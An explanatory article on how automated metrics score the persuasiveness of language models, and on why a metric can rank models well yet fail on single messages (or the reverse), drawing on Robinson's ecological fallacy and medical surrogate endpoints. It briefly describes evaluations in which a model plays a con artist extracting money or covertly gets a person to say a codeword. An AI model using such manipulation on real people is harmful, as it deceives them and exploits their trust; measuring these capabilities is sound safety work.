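# Ranking AI models versus predicting individual messages with automated persuasion metrics

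## What do automated persuasion metrics measure, and at what levels can they be right?

An automated persuasion metric scores how persuasive a text is without using human participants in the scoring. Researchers and AI developers apply such metrics to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The score is a proxy for the persuasion effect, which is the average change in people's attitudes or behaviour that a message or conversation causes, measured against a randomised control group. Only an experiment on people can measure this effect directly.

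Suppose two models each write 200 short messages in favour of the same policy. Each model is told simply to be persuasive for half of its messages and to use plenty of facts for the other half. Several thousand people read one message each, others read something unrelated, and a metric scores the same 400 messages. Someone could use the scores to judge which model persuades more, which instruction works better, which message is strongest, or which readers will change their minds. A metric that picks the right model may still do little better than chance at picking the right message, so a claim that a metric "works" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these questions its makers checked.

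### How an experiment yields a persuasion effect

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairly typical experiment. Participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterward, everyone rated the proposal again. The effect is the difference between the average final ratings of a persuasion group and the control group, in percentage points (pp). Ordinary members of the public moved their partners' ratings by 4.7 pp, and the AI systems' effect was 8.2 pp larger.

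Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, before any conversation starts, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the conversation. The control group is needed because people who answer the same question twice in twenty minutes often give different ratings, even when no one has tried to persuade them. The first rating mostly improves precision, because people start with very different views and the analysis can use their first ratings to remove much of that variation.

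However, no participant has both the persuasive and the control conversation, so the experiment can estimate only the average effect across a group, not the effect on any one person.

This takes a lot of people. The four experiments in that paper used 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, and the professional canvassers among the human persuaders earned £140 an hour. Leaving out the human persuaders saves their wages but not much time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 people over five months to compare 19 models and various ways of prompting and training them. Models can also change soon after they are measured. In the same study, the effect was 8.62 percentage points for the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.76 for the March 2025 version, so a measurement of the older version would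 have been badly out of date within eight months.

The effects of single messages are even harder to measure. With 1,108 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of ordinary members of the public at between 3.3 and 6.1 pp (a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data). If each of the 400 messages in the example needed about as many readers for similar precision, the experiment would need about 400,000 readings. Researchers also can't ethically test some kinds of persuasion, such as talking people out of their money, on unsuspecting participants.

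### The families of metric

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published automated methods and used each to rank the same fifteen models. The resulting rankings agreed only weakly. Most of the examples here come from these adapted methods.

An LLM judge is a language model used to rate or compare texts. In the test called Rationale, the evaluated model writes a justification for choosing one of two debate arguments, and GPT-4o compares it with a reference justification by the older GPT-4. Each pair is judged in both orders, because LLM judges can favour a text for coming first or last. The score is the share of comparisons the evaluated model wins. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) also uses an LLM judge, and checks it against real debates in which people had marked the replies that shifted their view.

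Other metrics use a scorer trained on human data. In the Rewrite Text test, the evaluated model rewrites a passage to make it more persuasive, and a small language model rates the rewrite against the original. That scorer was trained on Persuasive-Pairs, a set of 2,700 text pairs that three human annotators checked, according to the LLM Persuasion Safety Hub's *Resources* page. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. Persuasive-Pairs records which of two texts people found more persuasive, while the reward model was trained on how far people's stated beliefs moved after a conversation. These measures can differ, since a reader may find an argument persuasive without changing their opinion.

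A simulated persuadee is a language model that plays the person to be persuaded. In the Subjective Opinion test, it rates its support for a claim on a five-point scale, exchanges seven messages with the evaluated model, and rates the claim again. The score is the change in rating as a fraction of the largest change possible from the first rating.

Some methods turn persuasion into a game with a rule for winning. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, the evaluated model plays a con artist and a simulated persuadee holds $100. They talk for up to ten turns, a program checks the persuadee's replies for a payment, and the score is the average number of dollars paid. In MakeMeSay, the evaluated model must get the persuadee to say a secret codeword without noticing. These games also use parts of the other families of methods. Both need a simulated persuadee, and in MakeMeSay an LLM judge decides whether the persuadee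 noticed.

The simplest metrics count a feature of the text. Of these, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation has the most human data behind it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. This correlation shows that GPT-4o can count claims, but testing whether the claims persuade people requires an experiment.

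*LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review by Kamile Dementaviciute and colleagues, is the fullest survey of the field and sorts 30 automated methods from 27 papers. Dementaviciute and colleagues argue for automation because studies with people are costly, slow and ethically constrained. They report that only some of the methods have any human validation. Agreement with people is strong for methods that score arguments, but mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

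That pattern is a reason for caution about the strong results. The easiest test for a metric that scores arguments is to compare its scores with people's scores of the same arguments, because both rate the text, while the persuasion effect is a change in the reader.

### Four levels

A metric can be valid at one or more of four levels, which differ in what is compared and how much averaging the comparison involves.

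| Level | What the metric has to get right | What the comparison averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which AI model persuades more | Many messages and many people for each model |
| Condition | Which way of using a model, such as a prompt or a form of persuasion training, persuades more | Many messages and many people for each condition |
| Message | Which single message or conversation persuades more | The people who could receive it |
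| Person | Which person a given message persuades | Nothing |

Differences between models are easy to confuse with differences between conditions, because the same experiments often vary both and the differences are of similar size. Among the models in Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 pp, compared with 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for xAI's Grok-3. Among the prompting conditions, averaged over models, an instruction to argue with facts and evidence produced 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. A metric that is sensitive to facts could rank these prompts correctly and still rank models incorrectly if they differ in some other way. The distinction between models and conditions is partly a convention. Here, two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained differently count as two models, while extra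 persuasion training that researchers apply to an existing model counts as a condition.

At the message level, conversations are harder to evaluate than fixed texts. A thousand people can read the same paragraph, and their average response is the effect of that paragraph. But both participants shape a conversation, so each transcript has exactly one recipient, and researchers can't observe how other people would have responded to it. They can estimate which kinds of conversation tend to persuade, but the average effect of one particular conversation on everyone who might have had it is an idealisation.

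Most of the metrics above can't make predictions at the person level because they use no information about the reader. A claim count and a Rewrite Text score, for example, are the same whoever reads the text. Simulated persuadees are the exception, since a researcher can describe a particular person in the prompt. Reduce Meat, one of the nine methods, does a crude version of this. The evaluated model tries to persuade a simulated person, who is either easily persuaded or stubborn, to eat less meat. Here too, only human data can show whether such a description makes the simulated person respond as the real one would.

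### Correlation, agreement and calibration

Studies that validate a metric usually report a correlation. The standard kind, Pearson's r, measures how closely pairs of numbers fall along a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ (rho), applies the same calculation to the numbers' ranks, so it reflects their order but not the size of the gaps between them.

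Say five models have persuasion effects of 3, 6, 9, 10 and 12 pp, and a metric gives them scores of 41, 42, 43, 44 and 90. The metric ranks the models in the correct order, so ρ is 1. But the points lie well off a straight line, so r is only 0.67. Swapping the top two models' scores would lower ρ to 0.9.

A correlation across experimental conditions may not hold across individual conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that the number of fact-checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), which is among the strongest results in this field. The calculation used 13 data points. Each was a whole condition, such as coached debaters or an AI working under a speed limit, with a claim count averaged over at least 179 conversations. The result is strong evidence about differences between conditions, but by itself it doesn't show whether, of two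 conversations with the same AI, the one with more claims persuaded its reader more.

When a metric gives verdicts instead of numbers, such as "text A is more persuasive", the natural measure is how often its verdicts match people's. But two judges who guess will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts in the Rationale test with 211 human ones and found 77% agreement and a kappa of 0.62, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 40% of the pairs.

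None of these statistics shows that a metric is calibrated, meaning that someone can convert its value into the size of the effect on people. In the five-model example, the metric ranks the models perfectly, but one point on its scale corresponds to 3 pp at the bottom and less than 0.05 pp at the top. Even a perfect Pearson correlation wouldn't show calibration, because multiplying every score by ten leaves r unchanged. The nine methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared report dollars, win rates, rubric grades and changes in a questionnaire score. None of these units converts into percentage points of human opinion, so their study compares only rankings.

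Researchers calibrate a metric by fitting it to human results, but the resulting conversion rate may not hold elsewhere. Comparing prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points (pp) more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) then tested AI systems both at full speed and under a cap that held them to human message lengths and typing times. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. At the earlier rate, 25 extra claims would predict a difference of 7.5 pp, but the measured difference was 4.2 pp, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 5.5. The claim count put the two conditions in the right order but overstated the gap between them by more than three quarters. The models and policy issues had changed between the studies, and each extra claim may also add less persuasion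 as the count rises. The later paper relates persuasion to the logarithm of the claim count, so going from 12 claims to 37 corresponds to about the same increase in persuasion as going from 4 to 12.

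## How can one metric be right about models and wrong about messages, or the reverse?

Persuasiveness varies both between AI models and among the messages each model writes, and a metric can track one kind of variation without tracking the other. Messages from one model can differ greatly in how much they persuade, while the averages of different models lie close together. Averaging over many messages reduces the effect of variation within each model, so the result depends mainly on differences between models. The same split would arise for any quantity that varies both between groups and within them.

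### A model part and a message part

The persuasion effect of a message is the sum of two parts. The model part is the average effect of all the messages that the model that wrote it would write. The message part is how much better or worse this message does than that average. If a model's messages move readers by 6 pp on average and one of them moves readers by 9 pp, that message has a model part of 6 pp and a message part of +3 pp.

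The metric's score splits in the same way. Suppose this model's messages score 50 on average and this message scores 45. Its message part is then −5, so the metric scores a better-than-average message as below average. The metric could still correctly rank the model's messages, as a group, above those of another model.

Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. Because the message parts of any one model average to zero, the variance of all the effects is the variance of the model parts plus the variance of the message parts. L_Y is the share of the variance in effects that lies between models, and L_M is the same share for the metric's scores. If L_Y is 0.05, 5% of the variance in effects comes from which model wrote a message and 95% from differences among messages by the same model. In that case, if the effects of messages by the same model have a standard deviation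 of 4 pp, the models' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.9 pp.

A correlation is a covariance (the average product of two quantities' distances from their means) divided by both standard deviations. The covariance also splits in two. Multiplying out the parts gives four products, but the two that pair a model part with a message part average out to zero, again because message parts average zero within each model. What remains is the covariance of the model parts plus the covariance of the message parts. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

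r_pooled = √(L_Y × L_M) × r_between + √((1 − L_Y) × (1 − L_M)) × r_within

Here r_between is the between-model correlation, which compares the models' true averages. The within-model correlation, r_within, compares messages by the same model, and the formula assumes for simplicity that it is equal for every model. The pooled correlation, r_pooled, compares all the messages, regardless of which model wrote them. The formula uses true effects, but in a real experiment, error in the human measurements would pull the observed correlations toward zero.

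Suppose both shares are 0.05, the between-model correlation is 0.9 and the within-model correlation is 0.05. The weights in the formula are 0.05 and 0.95, so the pooled correlation is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.09. Someone who saw only the pooled correlation would probably discard the metric.

### What averaging does

Now average n messages from each model and compare the averages. The model part is identical in all n messages, so averaging leaves it alone. The message parts are positive for some messages and negative for others, and they mostly cancel. Their variance falls to one n-th of what it was, and so does their covariance:

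r_averages = [√(L_Y × L_M) × r_between + √((1 − L_Y) × (1 − L_M)) × r_within ÷ n] ÷ √([L_Y + (1 − L_Y) ÷ n] × [L_M + (1 − L_M) ÷ n])

Averaging over 200 messages per model cuts the message part's variance from 0.95 to 0.00475, less than a tenth of the model part's 0.05. The correlation is then about 0.0452/0.0548, or 0.83, so the metric ranks models well even though it looked worthless on single messages.

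A metric can also be right about messages and wrong about models. If both shares stay at 0.05 but the between-model correlation is −0.5 and the within-model correlation is 0.5, the pooled correlation is −0.025 + 0.475, or 0.45, which would count as respectable in most of the literature on text metrics. For averages over 200 messages, however, the correlation is about −0.41, so the metric would tend to rank the more persuasive models lower.

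| Messages averaged per model | Metric that is right about models | Metric that is right about messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled) | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| 50 | 0.67 | −0.22 |
| 200 | 0.83 | −0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | −0.48 |
| No limit | 0.90 | −0.50 |

The second metric's correlation falls with every message added and turns negative past 19 messages per model. Adding messages removes the message part, as it should, but that is the only part this metric gets right.

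If effects and scores follow bell curves, the correlations imply that the first metric picks the more persuasive of two models about 81% of the time when it has 200 messages from each, and the more persuasive of two messages by the same model about 52% of the time. The second metric picks the more persuasive model 36% of the time and the more persuasive message 67% of the time.

The pooled correlation reveals little about models when their averages lie close together. Suppose differences between models account for 5% of the variance in both the metric's scores and measured persuasion. A pooled correlation of 0.45 is then consistent with a between-model correlation of 1 if the within-model correlation is 0.42, or of −1 if the within-model correlation is 0.53. So a study that reports only the pooled figure shows roughly how well the metric works on messages, but almost nothing about how well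 it works on models. If models differ more, the pooled figure provides more information about them, but it is harder to tell which level it reflects.

The same formulas apply to conditions, such as two prompts for one model, with messages grouped by prompt instead of by author. This is why the claim count's strong results across conditions don't show whether it works for single conversations.

### A metric that ignores the message

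An extreme version of the first metric would give every message the score its model got on a test of general capability, without anyone reading the message. If more capable models are also more persuasive, this metric ranks models well, but it always gives two messages by the same model the same score.

In the formula, L_M is now 1, because all the variation in scores lies between models. The second term vanishes, and the within-model correlation is undefined because scores don't vary within a model. With the other inputs as in the first example (a between-model correlation of 0.9 and an L_Y of 0.05), the pooled correlation is √0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.20. This is more than twice the 0.09 of the first metric, which had a slight relation to the quality of individual messages. Averages over 200 messages correlate at 0.86. Although this metric is computed without using the messages, it scores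 higher than the first on both of the figures that a validation study is most likely to report.

Some common ways of reporting "message-level" performance don't reveal this. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a study of how well language models fill in missing parts of stories, gives two standard formulas. System-level correlation compares the models' averages, like the between-model correlation here. Sample-level correlation is calculated between the metric's scores and human scores across different models' answers to each test item, then averaged over all items. Despite its name, it only compares texts by different models. The capability score would also get a sample-level correlation of about 0.20 if topics made no difference to the effects. Only a comparison among texts by the same model shows how well a metric performs when the author's identity gives it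 no advantage.

The capability score also fails at the condition level. A model has the same score whether its prompt asks for facts or only for persuasion, although the prompt asking for facts persuaded more in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The score also wouldn't change if a developer trained an existing model to persuade without making it more capable in general.

Real metrics presumably fall somewhere between this extreme and a metric that scores every message accurately. For example, an LLM judge might score messages largely on their polish. If polish depends mostly on which model wrote the text, the judge's scores will behave much like a capability score.

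### Robinson's census figures

Social scientists met this problem long before language models existed. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* used the 1930 United States census to examine whether people born abroad were more likely to be illiterate. Among the 97 million people aged ten and over, Robinson's counts give illiteracy rates of 9.9% for the foreign-born and 3.1% for the native-born. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118.

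Robinson then computed the correlation from percentages for whole states, as many sociologists did when they had no data on individuals. States with a higher percentage of foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.526. Across the Census Bureau's nine larger geographic divisions, the correlation was −0.619. The sign flipped because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate. The percentages were correct, but they would have misled anyone who used them to decide which residents needed reading lessons.

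In 2011 the sociologist Manfred te Grotenhuis and two colleagues found that Robinson had used some wrong state data, and that the state correlation should be −0.46, which still has the wrong sign. Starmans (2018), in *Expeditie Robinson*, a Dutch essay on the history of the problem, considers the mistakes in Robinson's paper small and the warning justified.

In a second example from the paper, grouping people strengthens the correlation without reversing it. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine divisions. For persuasion metrics, a person corresponds to a message, and a state or division corresponds to a model.

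Robinson explained why group figures can't establish the correlation between individual traits. The census reported 76,000 Black residents of New England aged ten and over, and 244,000 illiterate residents. From these totals alone, the number of people in both groups could be anything from zero to 76,000; it was actually 4,000. A state's percentages depend only on such totals, but the individual correlation also depends on how many people were in both groups. Similarly, if an AI model's messages have an average score of 60 and an average effect of 8 percentage points, you can't tell from those averages whether the high-scoring messages were the persuasive ones.

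Robinson's equation relating the correlations is the pooled formula above, rearranged to put the between-group correlation on the left. Robinson's paper made the problem famous, but the psychologist Edward Thorndike had published a warning about it in 1939. *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) and *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) both point this out. The sociologist Hanan Selvin named it the "ecological fallacy" in 1958.

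*Bats, bugs, and babies* (2025), a commentary on epidemiological methods, gives a more extreme example with an invented dataset of 16 individuals in four groups. The group averages of two variables correlate at 0.998, while the correlation across all 16 individuals is −0.072. Within each group, however, the correlation is between −0.87 and −0.98. The positive relation between groups and the negative relation within them nearly cancel in the pooled figure. A metric can therefore be very informative at both levels, in opposite directions, and still have a pooled correlation near zero.

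### The fallacy in each direction

For persuasion metrics, the ecological fallacy is to assume that a metric that ranks models well also ranks individual messages well. For example, someone might learn that a metric's averages correlate at 0.83 with the persuasion effects of AI models, then use it to choose the strongest of ten drafts by one model or to flag the most manipulative conversations in a log. If the metric is like the first example, the choice will be little better than random. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes a similar gap in machine translation, where BLEU, a score based on overlapping words, correlated with human ratings at above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single sentences.

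The reverse mistake is to assume that a metric that works on individual messages will also rank models correctly. Starmans calls this the "atomistic fallacy", and other writers call it the "individualistic fallacy". Someone might learn that a metric picks the better of two messages two times in three, then use it to rank models, expecting the errors to cancel out when averaged over thousands of messages. In the second example, this would give the wrong order for nearly two pairs of models in three. This mistake is more tempting than the first because averaging does remove many kinds of error.

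Robinson saw only the danger of drawing conclusions about individuals from group data. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) reanalyzed the same census data and found that the race and birthplace of states' residents couldn't account for the large differences in illiteracy between states. State laws that segregated schools were strongly associated with illiteracy, especially among Black residents. A researcher who looked only at individuals would have missed a cause that operated on whole states. Similarly, models may differ in a feature that all of one model's messages share, and comparing those messages with each other wouldn't reveal it.

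Group-level evidence can be more trustworthy than individual-level evidence. In *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, Loney and Nagelkerke (2014) argue that this happens when something shifts whole groups without otherwise being connected to the outcome. Their examples include daily changes in air pollution and laws on bicycle helmets. People who choose to wear a helmet may also ride more carefully, so comparing wearers with non-wearers mixes the effect of the helmet with the effect of careful riding. A new law changes helmet use without making anyone more careful.

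Conversations with an AI have a similar problem. A curious and open-minded person may ask more questions, draw more factual claims out of the AI and also change their mind more readily. Claims and persuasion would then be correlated across conversations with a single model even if the claims had no effect. Researchers avoid this problem when they randomly assign people to prompts, because each prompt gets about the same share of open-minded people. The condition-level correlation is therefore better evidence about what claims do, though not conclusive, since a prompt that asks for facts may also change other things about a conversation. The correlation across conversations would still be the relevant one for predicting which conversation went with a large change of mind, whatever causes it.

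### Errors that cancel

Whether averaging helps depends on the kind of error in a metric's scores. The simplest kind is random error. An LLM judge may rate the same text differently on two occasions, or misread a joke in one message and a statistic in another. Averaging reduces this error, because its standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of messages. If the standard deviation is 20 points for single messages, it is about 1.4 points for an average of 200.

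Some systematic errors can be made to cancel out, as random ones do. Judges often prefer whichever of two texts comes first. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% from a much stronger one, MiniMax-M2.7. If each model's text comes first equally often, this preference helps both models equally and doesn't bias the comparison.

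Errors that depend on the topic cancel in a different way. Suppose a metric scores every message about healthcare 15 points too high and every message about zoning 10 points too low. If every model writes on the same topics, each model's average includes the same errors, and subtracting one average from another removes them exactly, no matter how large they are or how few topics there are. If one model writes mostly about healthcare and another mostly about zoning, the errors don't cancel, and the ranking partly reflects which model was given which topic.

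Even when models write on the same topics, a metric may overrate a particular model on a particular topic. Averaging also reduces these errors, but only as the number of topics grows, so two hundred messages on ten topics give the errors only ten independent chances to offset each other. The formula divides by n, which assumes that each message has an independent error, so it overstates the benefit of averaging when messages are near-copies or share a topic.

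One ordinary reason a metric works for models but fails for messages is that its topic errors cancel out when it ranks models, but not when it compares messages on different topics. Someone who uses the metric to choose between a healthcare message and a zoning message faces the full 25-point distortion.

### Errors that don't cancel

An error that depends on which model wrote the message is present in every message from that model. It is therefore part of the model component of the score, and averaging over the model's messages leaves it unchanged.

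A small error that depends on which model wrote a message can spoil a ranking of models. Suppose a metric gives each message its true effect plus a bonus that depends only on the model. Let L_Y be 0.05 again, and let the bonuses vary as much as the models' true averages but be unrelated to them. The metric then orders messages perfectly within each model, and the pooled correlation is 0.98, but the between-model correlation is only 0.71, and adding messages won't raise it. If the standard deviation of the bonuses doubles, the between-model correlation drops to 0.45, while the pooled correlation is still 0.91. Models differ much less than messages do, so an error that barely affects the pooled correlation can be as large as the differences between models. The between-model correlation becomes negative, as in the second worked example, only if the bonuses also tend to be larger for less persuasive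 models.

One source of such bonuses is judges' preference for their own family of models. *CyclicJudge* (2026) had five language models judge one another on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen tied for first when it was the judge but came last in the panel's combined ranking. On MindEval, a benchmark with subject-specific rubrics, four of the five judges produced the same order, so the problem is worse on some benchmarks than on others.

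A judge may also favour long texts. If one model habitually writes them, it gets a bonus nearly every time. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, adding meaningless padding led to a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the smallest judge and roughly 0.13 for the strongest. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this bias also varies by model family, so a correction worked out for one provider's judge may not suit another's. However, longer messages may contain more facts and actually persuade more, so a judge's preference for length is an error only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of length on readers.

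Refusals can cause the largest distortions. Suppose model A refuses 40% of requests to write persuasive text, and its completed messages score 70 on average. Model B never refuses, and its messages average 50. If refusals count as zero, A's average falls to 42 and B ranks higher. That ranking fairly reflects what an ordinary user would get from each model, but it is wrong about which model's messages are more persuasive. Scoring another 10,000 requests would not fix the error, because A's average would stay near 42. A study of message-level accuracy might not reveal the problem, since it would probably drop refusals before showing messages to participants.

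Machine translation researchers have measured this type of error directly. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examines XCOMET, the best metric in a 2023 competition, on Chinese-to-English translations by 15 systems. Its scores for single segments correlated with expert ratings at 0.65, which is high for this field, but the same score corresponded to different expert ratings depending on the system. An XCOMET score of 0.7 went with an average expert rating of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst, on a scale where 0 is flawless.

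As a result, XCOMET swapped the top two systems and moved the worst one from 15th place to 12th. Each system's score was an average over 1,976 segments, so random error can't have been the main reason. The metric's ranking of the 15 systems still has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the experts' ranking, because the worst system was so far behind the leaders that even a large bonus couldn't bring it near them. Errors of this kind matter most when models are close in quality.

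Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated how much unlimited data would help metrics compare systems. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation with a reference, disagreed with people about which system was better in 10.2% of 1,324 pairs of translation systems. With infinitely many translations to score and no noise in the human ratings, it would still disagree on 8.6%. For summaries, the disagreement rate of ROUGE, which counts words shared with reference summaries, would fall even less, from 29.6% to 29.4%.

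Wei and Jia also found that a slightly biased metric can pick the better of two systems more often than a small human study can, when there are few human ratings or the systems are very close in quality. Human ratings have no such bias by definition, since they are the standard, but they are noisy. However, in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found that the correlation with human judgment fell to near zero when they compared only summarisation systems with similar ROUGE scores, a common comparison in practice. The between-model correlation therefore depends on which models a study includes as well as on the metric, and almost any metric will look good on a set that runs from very weak to very strong models.

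### More judges, and judges that err equally

Using several judges would help if their errors were independent, but often they aren't. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that different judges tend to disagree with people on the same comparisons, and that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge. It also cites an analysis in which the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time when twelve judges unanimously chose the same response. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* likewise found that mixing judges from different families didn't make their errors independent. A panel can dilute one judge's preference for models from its own family, but it can't correct a preference that all of its members share.

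An inaccurate judge can still rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for every model. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) proved this in *LLMs Judging LLMs* for judges that give one of two verdicts, such as "persuasive" or "unpersuasive". Suppose a judge approves 90% of persuasive messages and 30% of unpersuasive ones, the rates used as an illustration in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). If half of one model's messages are persuasive, the judge approves 60% of them (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). If 40% of another model's messages are persuasive, it approves 54%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the order is still correct, as it will be for any two models if the judge approves persuasive messages more often than unpersuasive ones.

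If the judge is more lenient toward the weaker model, perhaps because the judge and that model are related, and approves 45% of its unpersuasive messages, that model's approval rate rises to 63% and the ranking reverses. The judge still does better than chance on messages from either model.

With three or more grades, equal treatment is no longer enough to guarantee that models are ranked correctly. Vossler and colleagues show that there are always sets of models whose true order can't be recovered from the judge's scores alone, even with unlimited data, because averages depend on the spacing between grades as well as their order. Suppose every message by model A has an effect of 4 pp, while half of model B's messages have no effect and half have an effect of 10 pp. B is better on average, by 5 pp to 4. A metric gives scores of 10, 60 and 70 to messages with effects of 0, 4 and 10 pp, whichever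 model wrote them. It puts every message in the correct order, but A's average score is 60 and B's is 40, so it ranks the models in the wrong order.

A metric can order messages perfectly, score every model's messages by the same rule, and still rank the models incorrectly. The metric in this example isn't calibrated, so averaging its scores puts the models in the wrong order. A metric whose scores level off early as persuasiveness rises will tend to underrate models that write a few extraordinary messages among many weak ones.

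Human labels can correct some of this error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a method for judges that return one of two verdicts. Researchers label a sample of texts by hand, use the labels to estimate both of the judge's error rates, and solve for the true share. In the example, an approval rate of 60% with error rates of 10% and 30% is corrected to 50%. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this method is more fragile for comparing models than for measuring one, since the error rates may differ between models. Applying the usual error rates to the lenient judge's 63% would give 55% for a model whose true share is 40%. Researchers would need human labels for that model's messages to detect the leniency.

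## Has the split been seen where both levels were measured on the same data?

Medical researchers have measured this split directly, because clinical trials often record both a proxy and the real outcome for the same patients. They call the proxy a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as death. Using a surrogate can shorten a trial by years. In one type of early breast cancer, about 6 years pass before 20% of patients have relapsed or died, and about 13 years before 20% have died.

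### A surrogate that works for patients but not for drugs

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a surrogate can be valid. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients who do well on the surrogate also tend to do well on the final outcome, and a single group of patients is enough to test it. Trial-level surrogacy means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome. Testing this takes several randomised trials, because each comparison of treatments supplies only one data point.

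Their main example is pathological complete response in breast cancer, meaning that a pathologist finds no invasive tumour in the tissue surgeons remove after a course of drugs. A meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients compared this response with event-free survival, roughly the time a patient lives without the cancer progressing or returning. Patients with a complete response had such events at 0.44 times the rate of other patients (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.51). Across the trials, however, a treatment's effect on the response rate accounted for only 3% of the variation in its effect on event-free survival (R² = 0.03, interval 0 to 0.25). The response could therefore help a doctor judge a patient's prospects, but a higher response rate wouldn't show that a new drug keeps patients free of cancer for longer.

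Buyse and colleagues explain how both results can be true. Some patients have a better outlook from the start, so they tend to do well on both measures. This would produce a correlation across patients even if eliminating the tumour did nothing for survival. A drug can also affect survival independently of the tumour, for example through lethal side effects years later. Finally, doctors may prescribe more aggressive treatment after surgery if some tumour remains. Patients who received the weaker drug then get more of this extra treatment, which narrows the difference in survival. Buyse and colleagues consider this extra treatment arguably the most important reason.

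Chance probably contributes too. Suppose 85% of patients with a complete response and 69% of the others are event-free after five years, which fits the ratio of 0.44. A drug that raises the response rate from 20% to 30%, and does nothing else, would raise event-free survival by only 1.6 percentage points. In a trial with two groups of 500 patients, about the average size here, the standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points. Most such trials would miss the effect even if eliminating the tumour did prolong survival.

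Critics of the meta-analysis also pointed out that it had few trials, mixed several types of breast cancer and compared very different treatments. But other researchers have found similar results. According to *Breast Cancer Patient's Outcomes after Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy and Surgery*, a second breast cancer meta-analysis, by Conforti and colleagues, found only a weak association between effects on the response and effects on survival. *Pathologic Complete Response and Survival in Rectal Cancer* found no correlation across randomised trials for that disease. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the response as grounds for accelerated approval of a breast cancer drug, but requires evidence on long-term outcomes for full approval.

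A surrogate can also be valid at both levels. Buyse and colleagues compared disease-free survival with overall survival in eight trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, which included 21,480 patients. The patient-level correlation was 0.90, and the trial-level R² was 0.85 after they excluded one outlying trial. The two measures agree partly because deaths count toward both.

### Surrogates that work for drugs but not for patients

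In multiple sclerosis, doctors use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to look for brain lesions. Buchka, Havla and colleagues (2025), in *Individual-level surrogacy of MRI lesions for disease severity in RRMS*, tested how well these lesions predict disability and relapses in individual patients, using ten trials with 5,673 participants. The two highest generalised R² values were 0.28 and 0.21, both for disability, and the rest were below 0.2.

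Nevertheless, *Resolving the clinico-radiological paradox in multiple sclerosis* reports that a treatment's effect on lesions is a good predictor of its likely effect on relapses. Researchers now routinely use MRI as the main outcome in early trials. This pattern is the reverse of the breast cancer result, although the evidence for the two levels comes from separate analyses.

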